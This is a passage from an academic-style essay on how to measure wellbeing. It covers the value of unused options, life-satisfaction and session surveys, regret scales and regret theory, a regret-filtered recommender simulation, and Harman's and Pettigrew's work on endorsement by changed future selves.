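The problem remains even if every option is attractive. The shopper who would enjoy any of the 24 jams has four times as many attractive options as she would have at the small table. But if she came for jam and is too undecided to buy any, she has one fewer successful choice. Horn says his theory gives no clear answer in cases like this, where attractive options increase but successes decrease. The objection relies only on the two things Horn says make a choice good, so it doesn't depend on a happiness survey.

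His second answer is more effective against Gilbert and Ebert. The students who could swap their prints had an additional option, and the ratings don't show that they made fewer successful choices. Horn can therefore say that they were at least as well off as the others, even though they liked their prints less. He is right that happiness and wellbeing aren't the same by definition, but happiness can still be useful evidence of wellbeing. People who aren't hedonists can also think it matters whether someone likes a picture they will be looking at for years, so Horn can dismiss the ratings only if the rest of his theory is right.

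### Options people never use

Suppose Ana would order the soup whatever else was on the menu. The other dishes don't make her better off if they matter only because she might want them, but they do if having a choice matters for its own sake.

We can't use the experiments on jam and prints to decide which view is right, because they measure the effects of having options, and something can be valuable in itself and still have bad effects. Gustafsson makes a similar point in reply to the objection that very large selections are too demanding. His paradox needs only three options, so it doesn't depend on anyone being overwhelmed.

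Sen compares two people who go without food, one because she has none and the other because her religion requires a fast. Sen thinks the second is in a better position because she could have eaten. This is convincing, but Sen also notes that the two can be described as doing different things, since only someone who could eat can fast. Having food available may benefit the religious woman by making her fast possible, in which case she uses the option even though she doesn't eat. Ana isn't doing anything comparable when she ignores the stale sandwich.

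Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to judge cases of this kind. Participants compared the insurance plans of two otherwise identical men who each needed minor surgery and four days in hospital. Each plan covered one to three hospitals, each with percentage ratings for staff quality and comfort. The choice of hospital did not affect the men's health. In one comparison, both plans included two good hospitals, and one plan also included a hospital rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort.

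For each of 15 comparisons, participants said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and which plan was better, all things considered. Sometimes a participant judged one plan better while saying that it offered more freedom and that its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. The researchers took this as a sign that the person valued freedom for its own sake. More than 80% of participants answered this way at least once, and they did so in 48% of the comparisons where it was possible. When judging freedom, the great majority answered as if they were counting hospitals. When judging which plan was better overall, they relied more on quality, although different people seemed to use different rules.

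This is evidence that many people care about choice beyond its usefulness, but not that choice makes anyone better off. The participants were judging plans for two imaginary men and would never stay in the hospitals themselves. They were also asked about freedom before they were asked which plan was better, which may have made freedom seem more important. Ferreira and colleagues chose this order so that people would take freedom into account. They found no sign that mistakes or a wish for flexibility explained the main result. Some participants preferred the smaller menu when the men might make a very serious mistake with the larger one.

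People may judge differently when the options are for themselves. Ferreira and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux (2020) in which participants valued a menu less than the option they liked best on it. Ranking menus by their best option would make the two equally valuable, and counting options would favour the menu. The participants may have been afraid of choosing the wrong option. Unlike the insurance customers, they could also limit their own options, which is itself a choice.

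Even if unused options have some value of their own, it would be strange if that value kept growing with every addition. Chappell's *"Objective Menu" Theories of Wellbeing* (2015) compares the good things in life to a menu from which people can pick different dishes. A diner who has no room for dessert misses something good but needn't regret it, and if she enjoyed her main course enough, dessert might not have improved the meal. A woman who has time for two films a week and a list of forty she would love gains very little from a forty-first, whereas a second film could add much more if she had only one she wanted to see.

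## Satisfaction as the measure

The woman with forty films on her list can tell an observer how much she enjoys her film evenings, so the observer doesn't have to work out what a forty-first film would add. But her answer will depend on whether the observer asks about one film, a whole evening, her mood at the time or her life as a whole.

### Four kinds of satisfaction

| What the person reports on | A typical question | Period |
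|---|---|---|
| An item | How many stars would you give this film? | The length of the film |
| A session | How satisfied are you with your visit today? | Minutes or hours |
| Mood | How happy do you feel right now? | One moment, sampled many times |
| Life as a whole | Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays? | "Nowadays", with no fixed start |

The life satisfaction question comes from the UK's Office for National Statistics, which collects answers on a scale from 0 to 10. *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) lists the wording of this and other well-known survey questions. Some refer to a definite period, such as how happy the person felt yesterday or whether they felt happy much of the time in the past week.

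Sampling someone's mood all day is expensive. The Day Reconstruction Method is a cheaper substitute. At the end of the day, people record what they did, who they were with and how they felt during each part of it.

Life satisfaction can differ from average mood. *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (Plant, 2025) quotes two examples from the philosopher Daniel Haybron. A gloomy philosopher may be satisfied with his life because he thinks his work is worthwhile. Someone in a small town may have a pleasant life but be dissatisfied because she longs for the city.

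The period also affects what a company can learn. Suppose a new way of ranking videos raises users' life satisfaction by 0.02 points, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. By a common rule of thumb, the company would need about

$$16 \times \left(\frac{2}{0.02}\right)^2 = 160{,}000$$

people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Star ratings, or a thumbs-up for an assistant's answer, are much more sensitive to changes in the product, but they are judgements of one item.

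### The case for asking people

Defenders of life satisfaction surveys value them mainly because they leave the judgement to the person. Plant quotes Clark and colleagues, who call the measure "democratic" because people assess their lives by "what they consider important to themselves". An observer doesn't have to decide whether Norah was thinking clearly when she took the Snickers. The UK Treasury now accepts policy appraisals based on wellbeing and uses life satisfaction as its main measure.

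Satisfaction reports can also reflect benefits that nobody chose. If a council reroutes lorries, people on the old route may sleep better without making any choice that an observer could record. Under Horn's theory, the quiet is good for them only if it leads to later choices, but the residents can report that they feel better.

People may also choose badly because they don't know how they will feel. *Ecological Engineering* argues that people are poor at predicting how events will affect their happiness because they underestimate how well they adapt. Someone might take a better-paid job expecting to be much happier, then find a year later that she is about as happy as before. Her choice reflects only her prediction, so a survey after the year is better evidence of how the job affected her happiness.

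Economists also use satisfaction data to put prices on things that aren't bought and sold. Suppose a spell of unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.6 points and an extra $10,000 of income raises it by 0.1. Unemployment then seems to cost $60,000. But as Benjamin and colleagues point out in their 2023 review, the meaning of this figure depends on the period people have in mind when they answer. If they are describing their life at the moment, the $60,000 is a one-time cost. If they are describing their whole lifetime, it is a cost per year, so the total is many times higher. Researchers have made different assumptions about which period answers to the same survey question describe.

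### Choosing the option that would make you happier

People who use satisfaction in place of choice data often assume that people choose what they think will satisfy them most. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) tested this assumption on 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University.

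The researchers wrote 13 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 a year and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the other pays $140,000 but allows only six. Other scenarios offered a choice between a cheaper home and a shorter commute, or between going home for Thanksgiving and saving the airfare. Most participants said which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied.

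The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average. In the sleep scenario, 87% of the Denver patients gave matching answers. Another 12% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and only 1% gave the opposite combination. If the mismatches came only from careless answers, we would expect them to be more evenly split. In all seven scenarios that set more money against something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

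Students' choices conflicted with their expected happiness more often in some important decisions than in trivial ones. Among those who expected one option to make them happier, only 5% said they would choose the other when deciding between an apple and an orange. When deciding between following their interests and a more practical career, 38% did, and nearly all of them would have taken the practical career.

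To explain the gaps, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to compare the options on 11 other aspects of life, including health, romance and social status. The students' predictions of their own happiness accounted for 38% of the variation in their choices, the other aspects alone for 21%, and all 12 together for 41%. A one-point rise in predicted happiness, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a rise of 0.46 points on a six-point choice scale. The next largest figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for family happiness and control over one's life, and 0.06 for social status. The other aspects added most in the career scenario, where they raised the variation explained from 24% to 37%.

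Happiness was therefore by far the best single predictor of choice, but people were willing to give some of it up. A company that relies on a single question is likely to miss the most in the decisions people care about most. Asking about life satisfaction instead of happiness helps a little. Among the Denver patients, answers about life satisfaction conflicted with choice 11% of the time, compared with 17% for each of two questions about happiness.

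Only 7% of the students said that any gap in their answers was a mistake, although 23% thought they would regret it. Some psychologists have interpreted such gaps as mistakes, but many of the students explained that they had weighed their own happiness against their family's, or short-lived happiness against long-term goals.

Weakness of will doesn't explain the results either. The researchers asked many participants which option they would *want* themselves to choose. These meta-choices differed from the predicted choices in 28% of cases, so people often expected to act against their own wishes. But purpose, control and the other factors still mattered when the researchers used meta-choices instead of predicted choices. This suggests Ferreira's confirmed choices would also sometimes differ from what satisfies people most.

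All the choices were hypothetical, and participants predicted their happiness rather than reporting it. Asking the same people both questions may also have encouraged them to give different answers. When separate groups answered, the average gap between the proportion who would choose an option and the proportion who thought it would make them happier fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. But a single scenario can miss a conflict between choice and predicted happiness. Some Denver patients chose between leaving a legacy and earning more at three different income levels. Among those whose answers changed consistently with income, 22% had a conflict at one or more levels, compared with an average of 12% at any one level.

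In a pilot question relevant to the value of options, the researchers asked students to compare a world in which women's political and economic freedoms had expanded with one in which they hadn't. Some students chose the freer world but expected to be happier in the other, and they outnumbered those who chose the less free world but expected to be happier in the freer one. A satisfaction survey would count the expansion as a loss for the first group, although they would choose it.

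### Splitting a few dollars with a stranger

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* that neither satisfaction scores nor choices are enough alone, because making a choice can itself change how people feel. Checking satisfaction scores against choices may therefore not correct them.

In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a woman has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love someone else to give her all of it, but she would feel guilty about taking it herself, so she always splits it equally. She would still split it equally if she could hand the decision to someone certain to favour her, because she would feel responsible for that too. An observer who relied on her choices would wrongly conclude that she would be worse off if someone gave her all the money.

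Asking her how happy she is avoids this problem, but the answer can depend on the word used in the question. Suppose a man scores 3 for hunger and 6 for tiredness, where higher numbers mean he feels better. If he says his happiness is 4, he has given hunger twice the weight of tiredness, since $(2 \times 3 + 6)/3 = 4$. If he says his satisfaction is 5, he has reversed the weights, since $(3 + 2 \times 6)/3 = 5$. The weights depend on what he associates with the words "happiness" and "satisfaction", which may have little to do with how much he minds being hungry or tired.

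The researchers tested these ideas in an online experiment that 2,800 people completed in 2021. In some rounds, participants chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, such as $2 each or $4 for themselves and nothing for the stranger. In other rounds, a computer set the division. After each round, participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, sense of fairness, sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction on five-point scales. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight participants gave each feeling, then converted the totals into dollars.

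Happiness and satisfaction predicted choices best, but guilt also helped predict them. Among options with the same ratings for happiness, satisfaction and the other feelings, people were about 13 percentage points less likely to choose one that would make them feel extremely guilty than one that wouldn't make them feel guilty at all. Bernheim and colleagues found that people gave bad feelings such as guilt more weight when choosing than when rating happiness and satisfaction.

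People were also more satisfied with the same division when the computer set it than when they chose it themselves. On average, the difference was worth $1.03 for selfish divisions and $0.37 for fairer ones. A planner who copied people's choices would therefore overestimate how much they would benefit from an imposed fair division. When participants knew which alternative the computer had not selected, the difference was still $0.76 for selfish divisions but too small to distinguish from zero for fairer ones.

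In a third set of rounds, people could take a payment and leave without the stranger learning there had been a choice. Economists often use decisions like this to work out what a choice is worth to someone. In one version, where the alternatives were $2 each or $4 for one and nothing for the other, people's decisions to leave implied that playing was worth $4.11, while their feelings implied $5.01. In another version, the two estimates nearly agreed. Leaving felt worse than receiving the same money from the computer, so letting people choose whether to face a choice didn't remove the problem.

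The experiment involved small sums and a situation likely to provoke guilt. Choosing a film probably involves much less guilt, so we wouldn't conclude that people are generally better off when a computer chooses for them. The argument about weights applies more widely. A company could ask about several feelings separately and use people's considered choices to weight them, as the experiment did. This still assumes that only feelings matter to wellbeing, which the researchers acknowledge is open to dispute.

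### People who score differently

Participants in the 2012 surveys compared two options, so someone who tends to give high scores would give both high scores. Most satisfaction surveys ask for a single score, and Benjamin and colleagues warn that differences in how people use the scale may matter more in those surveys.

Suppose Ada and Ben have the same pleasant, ordinary evening, and Ada rates it 9 out of 10 while Ben rates it 6. If half of an app's users rate like Ada and half like Ben, the average is 7.5. If the app then attracts more people like Ada until they make up three-quarters of its users, the average rises to 8.25, although nobody is having a better evening.

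The company could subtract each person's usual score and look only at changes. This corrects the scores if Ada always scores three points higher than Ben for the same experience, but not if Ben also uses a narrower part of the scale, so that an equal improvement adds two points to Ada's score and one to his. It can also remove real differences, since Ada may give 9s because she enjoys her evenings more. Asking both of them to score the same described evening would help separate these explanations, provided they imagine it the same way.

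### Getting used to a bad situation

Adaptation makes satisfaction scores harder to interpret. A woman might rate her home 8 out of 10, then 4 after a motorway opens nearby, and 7 two years later. She may have stopped noticing the noise, in which case a hedonist would say that the recovery is real. Or she may still sleep badly but have come to think that 7 is as much as someone like her can expect, so her life hasn't recovered even though her score has.

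An observer could ask how often she woke last night, or whether she would pay to live somewhere quiet. If she wakes as often as she did at first, the 7 is misleading. If she sleeps well and wouldn't pay anything, it is much more believable. Adaptation is a good reason to collect other evidence alongside satisfaction, but not to ignore people who say they are content. It is a more serious problem for comparisons over several years, because both the person's situation and their standards may have changed.

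### Being satisfied by something false

A man may be delighted with a financial adviser who is secretly losing his savings. He would give the adviser five stars, and he may report high life satisfaction until he tries to retire. His scores would fall in a later survey only if he had learned of the losses by then.

Hedonists can accept that the deception did the investor no harm if it never affected how he felt. Most desire theorists would say it did harm him, because he wanted his savings to be safe and they weren't. L. W. Sumner, who makes life satisfaction central to wellbeing, deals with such cases by counting satisfaction only when it is informed and the person's own. This gives a more plausible verdict on the investor, but it means that a satisfaction survey isn't enough, because someone also has to check whether his savings are safe.

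### Life satisfaction as a theory of wellbeing

Some philosophers treat life satisfaction as a fourth theory of wellbeing, separate from hedonism, desire theories and objective lists. Plant argues that it is neither separate nor plausible.

Plant starts by asking why being satisfied with your life would be good for you. If the answer is that it feels good, then other pleasant feelings should count too, and the life satisfaction theory of wellbeing becomes hedonism. Its supporters therefore have to say that satisfaction matters as a judgement, because each person has the authority to decide what makes their own life go well. Plant thinks this makes the theory a version of what Derek Parfit called the global desire theory, on which wellbeing depends on people's desires about their lives as a whole.

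Haybron has resisted this kind of comparison because satisfaction is an attitude, while getting what you want is a state of the world. The investor, for example, is satisfied with his life but lacks the secure savings he wants from it. The two theories agree about him only if a global desire can count as met whenever he believes it is.

Plant's two main objections don't depend on the classification. The first is that, if satisfaction determined wellbeing, people could make their lives go well or badly for any reason and at any time. A man in terrible circumstances could decide that his life was going perfectly because it was Tuesday, and he would be right. A supporter could require the judgement to be stable and informed, but would then have to explain why those requirements matter if wellbeing depends only on the person's own judgement.

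The second objection is that young children and some animals can't judge their lives as a whole, so the theory implies that nothing can be good or bad for them. A supporter could use a different theory for babies, perhaps one based on pleasure and pain. But pain is still bad for people once they are old enough to judge their lives, so the other theory would presumably apply to adults as well.

We think the second objection shows that life satisfaction is not a complete account of wellbeing, but it is a much weaker objection to using the surveys. Plant, who is sympathetic to hedonism, thinks they capture something important about how people's lives are going and objects only to treating them as the ideal measure.

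### Liking the film or liking the website

Recommender researchers usually ask about something much narrower than life satisfaction, but it isn't always clear what the answers refer to. In *Easy to Please*, Schaffer, O'Donovan and Höllerer (2018) distinguish satisfaction with a choice from liking the system that helped someone make it, since a person can find an excellent film on an infuriating website. Yet in earlier studies, people's answers about their choices and about the system often correlated above 0.7, high enough to doubt that the questions measured different things. An attractive interface might put people in a good mood and lead them to rate their choices more highly.

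Another possibility is that some people are pleased with almost everything. To test this, the researchers had 526 people use a film website built for the study. Participants first rated their satisfaction with ten films picked at random, which showed how easily pleased they were. They then spent at least 12 minutes making a list of five to seven films they hadn't seen. Afterwards, the researchers hid the website and asked about each chosen film separately.

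Once Schaffer and colleagues accounted for how easily pleased people were, they could measure satisfaction with the chosen films separately from attitudes to the website. This is a useful correction that needs only a few extra ratings from each person. But the participants hadn't yet watched the films they were rating, so their answers were predictions. The researchers suggest it would be better to ask people just after they have seen the film.

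## Regret and later endorsement as the measure

A woman who rates a film as soon as it ends can report how much she enjoyed it, but she doesn't yet know how staying up to watch it will affect her. The man who watched videos until eleven rated the session 4 before he knew he had missed his course deadline. An observer who saw only his choices and rating would find nothing wrong. His regret at breakfast reflects the missed deadline, and because it is his own judgement, nobody else has to decide what he should care about.

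Later endorsement can also correct measures of choice and satisfaction that rate an experience too low. A girl who hates piano practice at twelve, and does it only because her parents insist, may be grateful for it at thirty.

### Bad decisions and bad luck

Suppose a patient can choose between two operations, one that works for 95 of every 100 patients and one that works for 80. She picks the first, and it fails. She will be disappointed, but she has no reason to think she should have chosen differently. Another patient who picks the second without looking at the figures, and recovers, has made a worse decision but may never regret it.

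Questionnaires don't always separate regret from disappointment. *The Regret Elements Scale* discusses an earlier questionnaire that was designed to distinguish them but had only two items specific to regret. Both items concerned people's thoughts, although regret also includes a feeling. A man may think he should have bought a house in 1995 without feeling bad about it, while a woman may feel bad about turning down a job even though she still thinks she was right to.

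Asking people to reconsider the decision itself can reduce the influence of luck. Ferreira cites Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition of a rational choice as one the person doesn't regret after going through an analysis of the decision "with no additional information". The first patient's choice would pass this test. But she can't forget that the operation failed, and knowing this may affect how she remembers the odds.

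Luck is less of a problem when a hospital averages reports from thousands of patients. If one operation fails for 5% of patients and another for 20%, and only those patients regret having it, the regret rates will equal the failure rates. Some patients will regret a decision that was sound when they made it, but the averages will still rank the operations correctly. This works only if the two groups were equally ill beforehand and judge their results by the same standard.

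### The Decision Regret Scale

The best-known regret questionnaire, Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale*, measures "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision. Patients rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree): that it was the right decision, that they regret the choice, that they would make the same choice again, that the choice did them a lot of harm, and that the decision was a wise one.

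To score the answers, a researcher reverses those about regret and harm so that a higher number always means more regret, then subtracts 1 from each answer, multiplies by 25 and averages the results. The score runs from 0 to 100. The PhenX Toolkit's scoring instructions call for adding the five results instead of averaging them, but the total could then reach 500, and the same instructions give 100 as high regret.

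Suppose a patient has severe side effects but is sure that she chose well. She strongly agrees that the decision was right and wise and that she would make it again, and strongly disagrees that she regrets it. She also strongly agrees that it did her a lot of harm. She scores 0 on four statements and 100 on the one about harm, so her average is 20 even though she reports no regret. Her willingness to make the same choice again, which is close to Ferreira's idea of a confirmed choice, would be a better guide to what she thinks of the decision.

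Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003), in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, gave the statements to four groups of patients who faced different decisions. They examined how the scores correlated with satisfaction, uncertainty about the decision and health outcomes. This is a sensible check that a new scale measures something real. But regret is most useful when it differs from satisfaction, and a correlation between them can't show which to believe in those cases.

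### Regret that people expect

Regret can also influence a decision before anyone makes it. In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published regret theory, which assumes that people anticipate how they will feel if the other option turns out better. If someone chooses $A$ over $B$, the value of choosing $A$ is

$$\sum_j p_j\,\bigl[a_j + R(a_j - b_j)\bigr],$$

where $p_j$ is the chance of circumstance $j$, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are what the two options would be worth to the person in that circumstance. $R$ is negative when $A$ turns out worse than $B$, which is regret. It can be positive when $A$ turns out better, which Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing.

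For example, a camper can sleep in a valley, which is worth 5 to her whatever the weather, or on a mountain, which is worth 4 under cloud and 13 under a clear sky. One night in ten is clear. Ignoring regret, the valley is slightly better, at 5 against $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 13 = 4.9$. Now suppose that regret costs her a tenth of the square of whatever she has missed, and that she gets no extra pleasure from having chosen well. On a clear night in the valley she misses 8 units, so her regret is 6.4. On a cloudy night on the mountain she misses 1 unit, so her regret is 0.1. The values become

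$$\text{valley: } 5 - 0.1 \times 6.4 = 4.36, \qquad \text{mountain: } 0.9 \times (4 - 0.1) + 0.1 \times 13 = 4.81.$$

She goes up the mountain to avoid a small chance of a large regret. If she couldn't see the sky from the valley, she would never learn what she had missed, so the valley would be worth 5 again and she would stay there.

Regret theory describes what people choose, so it doesn't settle whether the camper is right to let regret influence her. If regret is painful, avoiding it is a benefit, and a hedonist would count it. But feeling regret doesn't mean the choice was a mistake. If she camps in the valley and the night is clear, she may feel terrible about a decision that gave her the better chance of a good night.

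### Filtering recommendations by expected regret

Uğurel and Yabe turn their definition of regret into a rule for apps that suggest where to go. The app recommends a place only if its expected regret is below a ceiling. Regret here is how far the place's benefit, minus travel costs, falls short of the best alternative's. Uğurel and Yabe also test a filter that ignores the alternatives and passes a place only if the trip is likely enough to be worth its cost. If no place passes the filter, the app makes no suggestion.

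They tested both filters on 250 simulated people in a simulated city over 60 days and averaged the results of five runs. The recommenders learned from feedback for 59 days, and the results come from the last day. The people had different incomes, personalities and ways of deciding. For instance, some looked for the greatest benefit, while others took the first acceptable place or returned to the last place they had visited. A simulation makes it possible to compare the same person's day with and without a recommendation, which nobody can do in real life.

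| Policy | Average net benefit of a trip | Trips that cost more than they were worth | People worse off than with no recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| At least a 60% chance that the trip is worth its cost | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Ceiling on expected regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

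The ceiling on regret closes about half the gap between the ordinary recommender and perfect knowledge and reduces the number of people worse off by about 21%. Uğurel and Yabe give higher figures, roughly two-thirds and 30%, which their own tables don't support. The best ceiling was lenient and ruled out only the suggestions with the highest expected regret. Stricter ceilings lowered the average benefit because people fell back on their own choices, which were often worse.

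The ranking of the policies stayed the same in 34 of 35 checks with different settings. But regret in the simulation is the difference between two estimates, not something anyone feels or reports. In practice, the app estimates the best alternative only from the places it would have suggested, so a café that isn't on its list can't add to the regret, however much the user would have liked it. The study shows that such a filter could help if the app's estimates were good enough. Uğurel and Yabe acknowledge that they haven't checked their simulated people against real travellers.

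### When to ask

People may regret different things at different times. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about two investors who had each missed out on $1,200. Mr George had sold the shares that would have made him the money, while Mr Paul had considered buying them but done nothing. Of the participants, 92% thought Mr George would feel greater regret.

*The Temporal Pattern to the Experience of Regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994) found that people looking back on their lives tended to regret what they hadn't done more than what they had. In a telephone survey of 60 adults, 75% said this was true of them. In another study, 77 people described 213 regrets. Ten concerned events outside the person's control, and 63% of the rest were about failing to act. Eleven people's regrets were about not pursuing an interest, but nobody regretted time spent on one, even if they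 had since given it up.

Gilovich and Medvec suggested that regret about actions is stronger at first, but regret about inaction lasts longer. They asked 80 students about Jim, who changes university, and Dave, who considers changing but stays. Both end up unhappy with their decisions. Of the students, 76% thought Jim would regret his decision more at first, but 64% thought Dave would regret his more in the long run. They also asked 32 adults about their own regrets. When considering the past week, 53% most regretted something they had done. When considering their whole lives, 84% most regretted something they had not done.

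There are several plausible reasons for this. People can often repair the results of an action, for example by leaving a job they shouldn't have taken. They also forget what held them back from acting. And while the harm from an action is limited to what happened, people can keep imagining the benefits of an action they didn't take.

Later research gives the pattern qualified support. Kahneman thought that long-term regrets about inaction were mostly wistful and not very troubling, so he joined the original researchers, Gilovich and Medvec, to investigate. Their paper, *Varieties of regret*, found that regrets about actions mainly produced "hot" emotions such as anger. A 2022 replication attempt by Yeung and Feldman had mixed results, according to *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, an entry in FORRT's replication database. They found a weaker effect in the telephone survey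 and the stories about students, but did not find it when people compared their own recent and lifelong regrets. The comparison of people's own regrets matters most for measuring wellbeing, because the stories test only what people believe about regret.

Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, tested the pattern again with members of the public. Silicon Canals, a news site, reports that among 2,600 people, the balance of regrets again shifted towards inaction over longer periods, but inaction didn't clearly dominate lifetime regrets. So when people are asked probably affects their answer, but nobody can reliably say by how much.

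The next morning, the man may mostly regret the third hour of videos. In ten years, he probably won't remember the videos but may still wish he had taken the course. A company that surveys its users only the next day would miss most regrets like the one about the course.

### Errors in looking back

People's later judgments aren't always more accurate than their earlier ones. Gilovich and Medvec describe a study in which Cornell students and alumni estimated how much an extra demanding course would affect, or would have affected, their grades, sleep and social lives. Alumni who had left about three and a half years earlier estimated less disruption than current students. They hadn't taken the extra course either, so they had no better evidence about it. They may have forgotten how busy they had been.

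Hindsight bias is a separate error, in which people who learn how something turned out come to think they could have predicted it. An investor whose shares have collapsed may remember warning signs that seemed no more important at the time than a dozen reassuring signs. His regret is sincere, but his original decision was better than it now looks to him.

People also regret choices when only chance was involved. In an experiment by Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues (*What You See is What You Regret*), 48 people played a game where they guessed which of 36 blocks hid an emerald. In some rounds, they first had to shortlist between one and sixteen blocks to consider more carefully. The shortlist didn't affect their chances, but when they lost, they reported about 7 points more regret on a 100-point scale in rounds with a shortlist than in rounds without one. Regret about the block they had passed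 up increased more than regret about the one they had chosen.

Regret was about 0.9 points lower for each extra block on the shortlist. The same happened in two related experiments in which the researchers highlighted "hot" numbers on a roulette grid. Petrova and colleagues suggest that each alternative is less noticeable when there are many of them. An emerald was worth only 25 cents, so major decisions may work differently. But the results suggest that comparing two designs by how much regret they cause could be misleading. A shop that shows customers one rejected alternative beside their purchase could cause more regret than one that shows sixteen, even if both sell the same things at the same prices.

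People can't regret missing an option they have never heard of. A patient whose doctor mentions only two treatments may be content with her choice for the rest of her life, although a third would have cured her. Surveying more of the doctor's patients would average out the effects of luck, but it wouldn't reveal the missing treatment, because none of them know about it. An evaluator has to find out what the alternatives were and either tell the patients about them or compare the results directly. A company could therefore reduce its users' regret by hiding alternatives.

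### Glad because the choice changed you

Even a well-informed person with an accurate memory may approve of a choice that was worse for her. The philosopher Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a harmless case in which she is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She knows that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work. This seems to be good reasoning.

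A fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way that if she has a baby, she will love the child and be glad she had it. Harman thinks the girl should still wait until she is older. Her later gladness wouldn't be a mistake, because a mother can accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer that her child exists. She needn't have forgotten anything or deceived herself.

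Harman traces the trouble to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. According to the principle, if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and doesn't expect to be worse informed or a worse judge by then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle about beliefs is plausible, because beliefs are always supposed to be true. If you know that you will believe something tomorrow on better evidence, you have good reason to believe it today. But reasonable preferences depend partly on whom you love, and that changes. The girl can't yet love a child who doesn't exist, so she lacks her later self's reason for preferring that the child exist.

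Harman's other main example is a couple deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they will probably love the deaf adult their child becomes and be glad of their decision. Harman argues that their later gladness doesn't show they should decide against it. She also assumes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, which she admits is controversial, but her argument doesn't depend on this assumption.

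In many of these cases, the person would be glad whatever she did. If the girl waits and has a son in her twenties, she will be glad she waited, because otherwise he wouldn't exist. Suppose that 95% of women who have a child at fourteen are glad they did, and 95% of women who wait are glad they waited. We then can't learn which choice is better from a mother's gladness. Comparing how strongly people feel doesn't solve this. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and is barely managing. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love that child far more intensely than she would appreciate a prudent decision not to have it.

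Harman still thinks the reasoning about the paper is good, because working is better for her and that is why she will be glad. Being glad later is usually evidence that a choice was good, unless something else explains the gladness, such as misleading evidence, love for a particular person, or being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. A survey that asks people whether they are glad should therefore also ask why.

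Harman also considers the reverse case, in which someone reasonably regrets a choice that was best in every way they should care about. She can't find a clear example but leaves the question open. A parent who suffers torture to save a child's life, for instance, has a terrible experience but wouldn't reasonably wish to have chosen otherwise. If reasonable regret about such good choices is rare, considered regret may be better evidence of a mistake than endorsement is of a good choice, though regret based on luck or hindsight would still mislead.

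### The earlier self and the later self

In another of Harman's examples, someone who likes challenging authority considers joining the army reserves. Service would make him tougher and more respectful of authority, and he would come to value those changes, though he doesn't now. Philosophers have disagreed about whether his present or later values should guide the decision.

Krister Bykvist discusses a similar problem in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). A man knows that if he marries he will prefer to be single, and that if he stays single he will prefer to be married, so he will regret either choice. Bykvist argues that the man should compare how he would feel about each life while living it, and ignore how he would feel about the life he didn't lead. Suppose that as a husband he would rate marriage 6 and single life 10, while as a bachelor he would rate single life 3 and marriage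 5. Minimising regret would favour staying single, since he would think he had missed 4 units as a husband but only 2 as a bachelor. On Bykvist's view marriage is better, because he would rate married life 6 while living it and single life only 3.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), gives weight to more than one self. A person should combine the values of past, present and future selves in a weighted average. Suppose the potential recruit now rates army life 2 and civilian life 8. If he enlists, he will rate army life 9, and if he doesn't, he will go on rating civilian life 8. Leaving his past selves aside, and giving his future self a weight of $w$, enlisting is worth

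$$2(1-w) + 9w = 2 + 7w,$$

while staying a civilian is worth 8. He should enlist only if $w$ is more than $6/7$, or about 86%.

This makes the disagreement between the two selves explicit, but someone has to choose how much weight each self gets. Counting only the soldier's rating would justify any change of character thorough enough that the changed person endorses it, while leaving his rating out would ignore the person who has to live the life. The calculation also assumes that the soldier's 9 and the civilian's 8 are on the same scale, which is as doubtful as it was for two people who rate the same pleasant evening differently.

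In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent is one of her main examples. If people can't know beforehand what parenthood would be like for them, they can't assign it a value, so they can't choose in the usual way, by comparing how good their lives would be with and without children. Paul suggests that they can still choose by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

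Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that pregnancy and parenthood are impossible to imagine in advance. Even if they were impossible to imagine, she argues, a woman could decide rationally by relying on what other people tell her about their value. One objection is that parents who are asked about this will be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. We think this is a good reason to ask them about particular things, such as sleep, money, friendships and whether they enjoy ordinary days, instead of whether they would do it again.

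On Walter Horn's theory, a choice succeeds if the person gets what they approved of beforehand, so the recruit who wants to join the army and is accepted has succeeded even if he ends up hating it. This has an advantage over later endorsement, because the person's approval comes before the choice can change them. But it also means that the second and third hours of videos still count as successes after the man comes to regret them.

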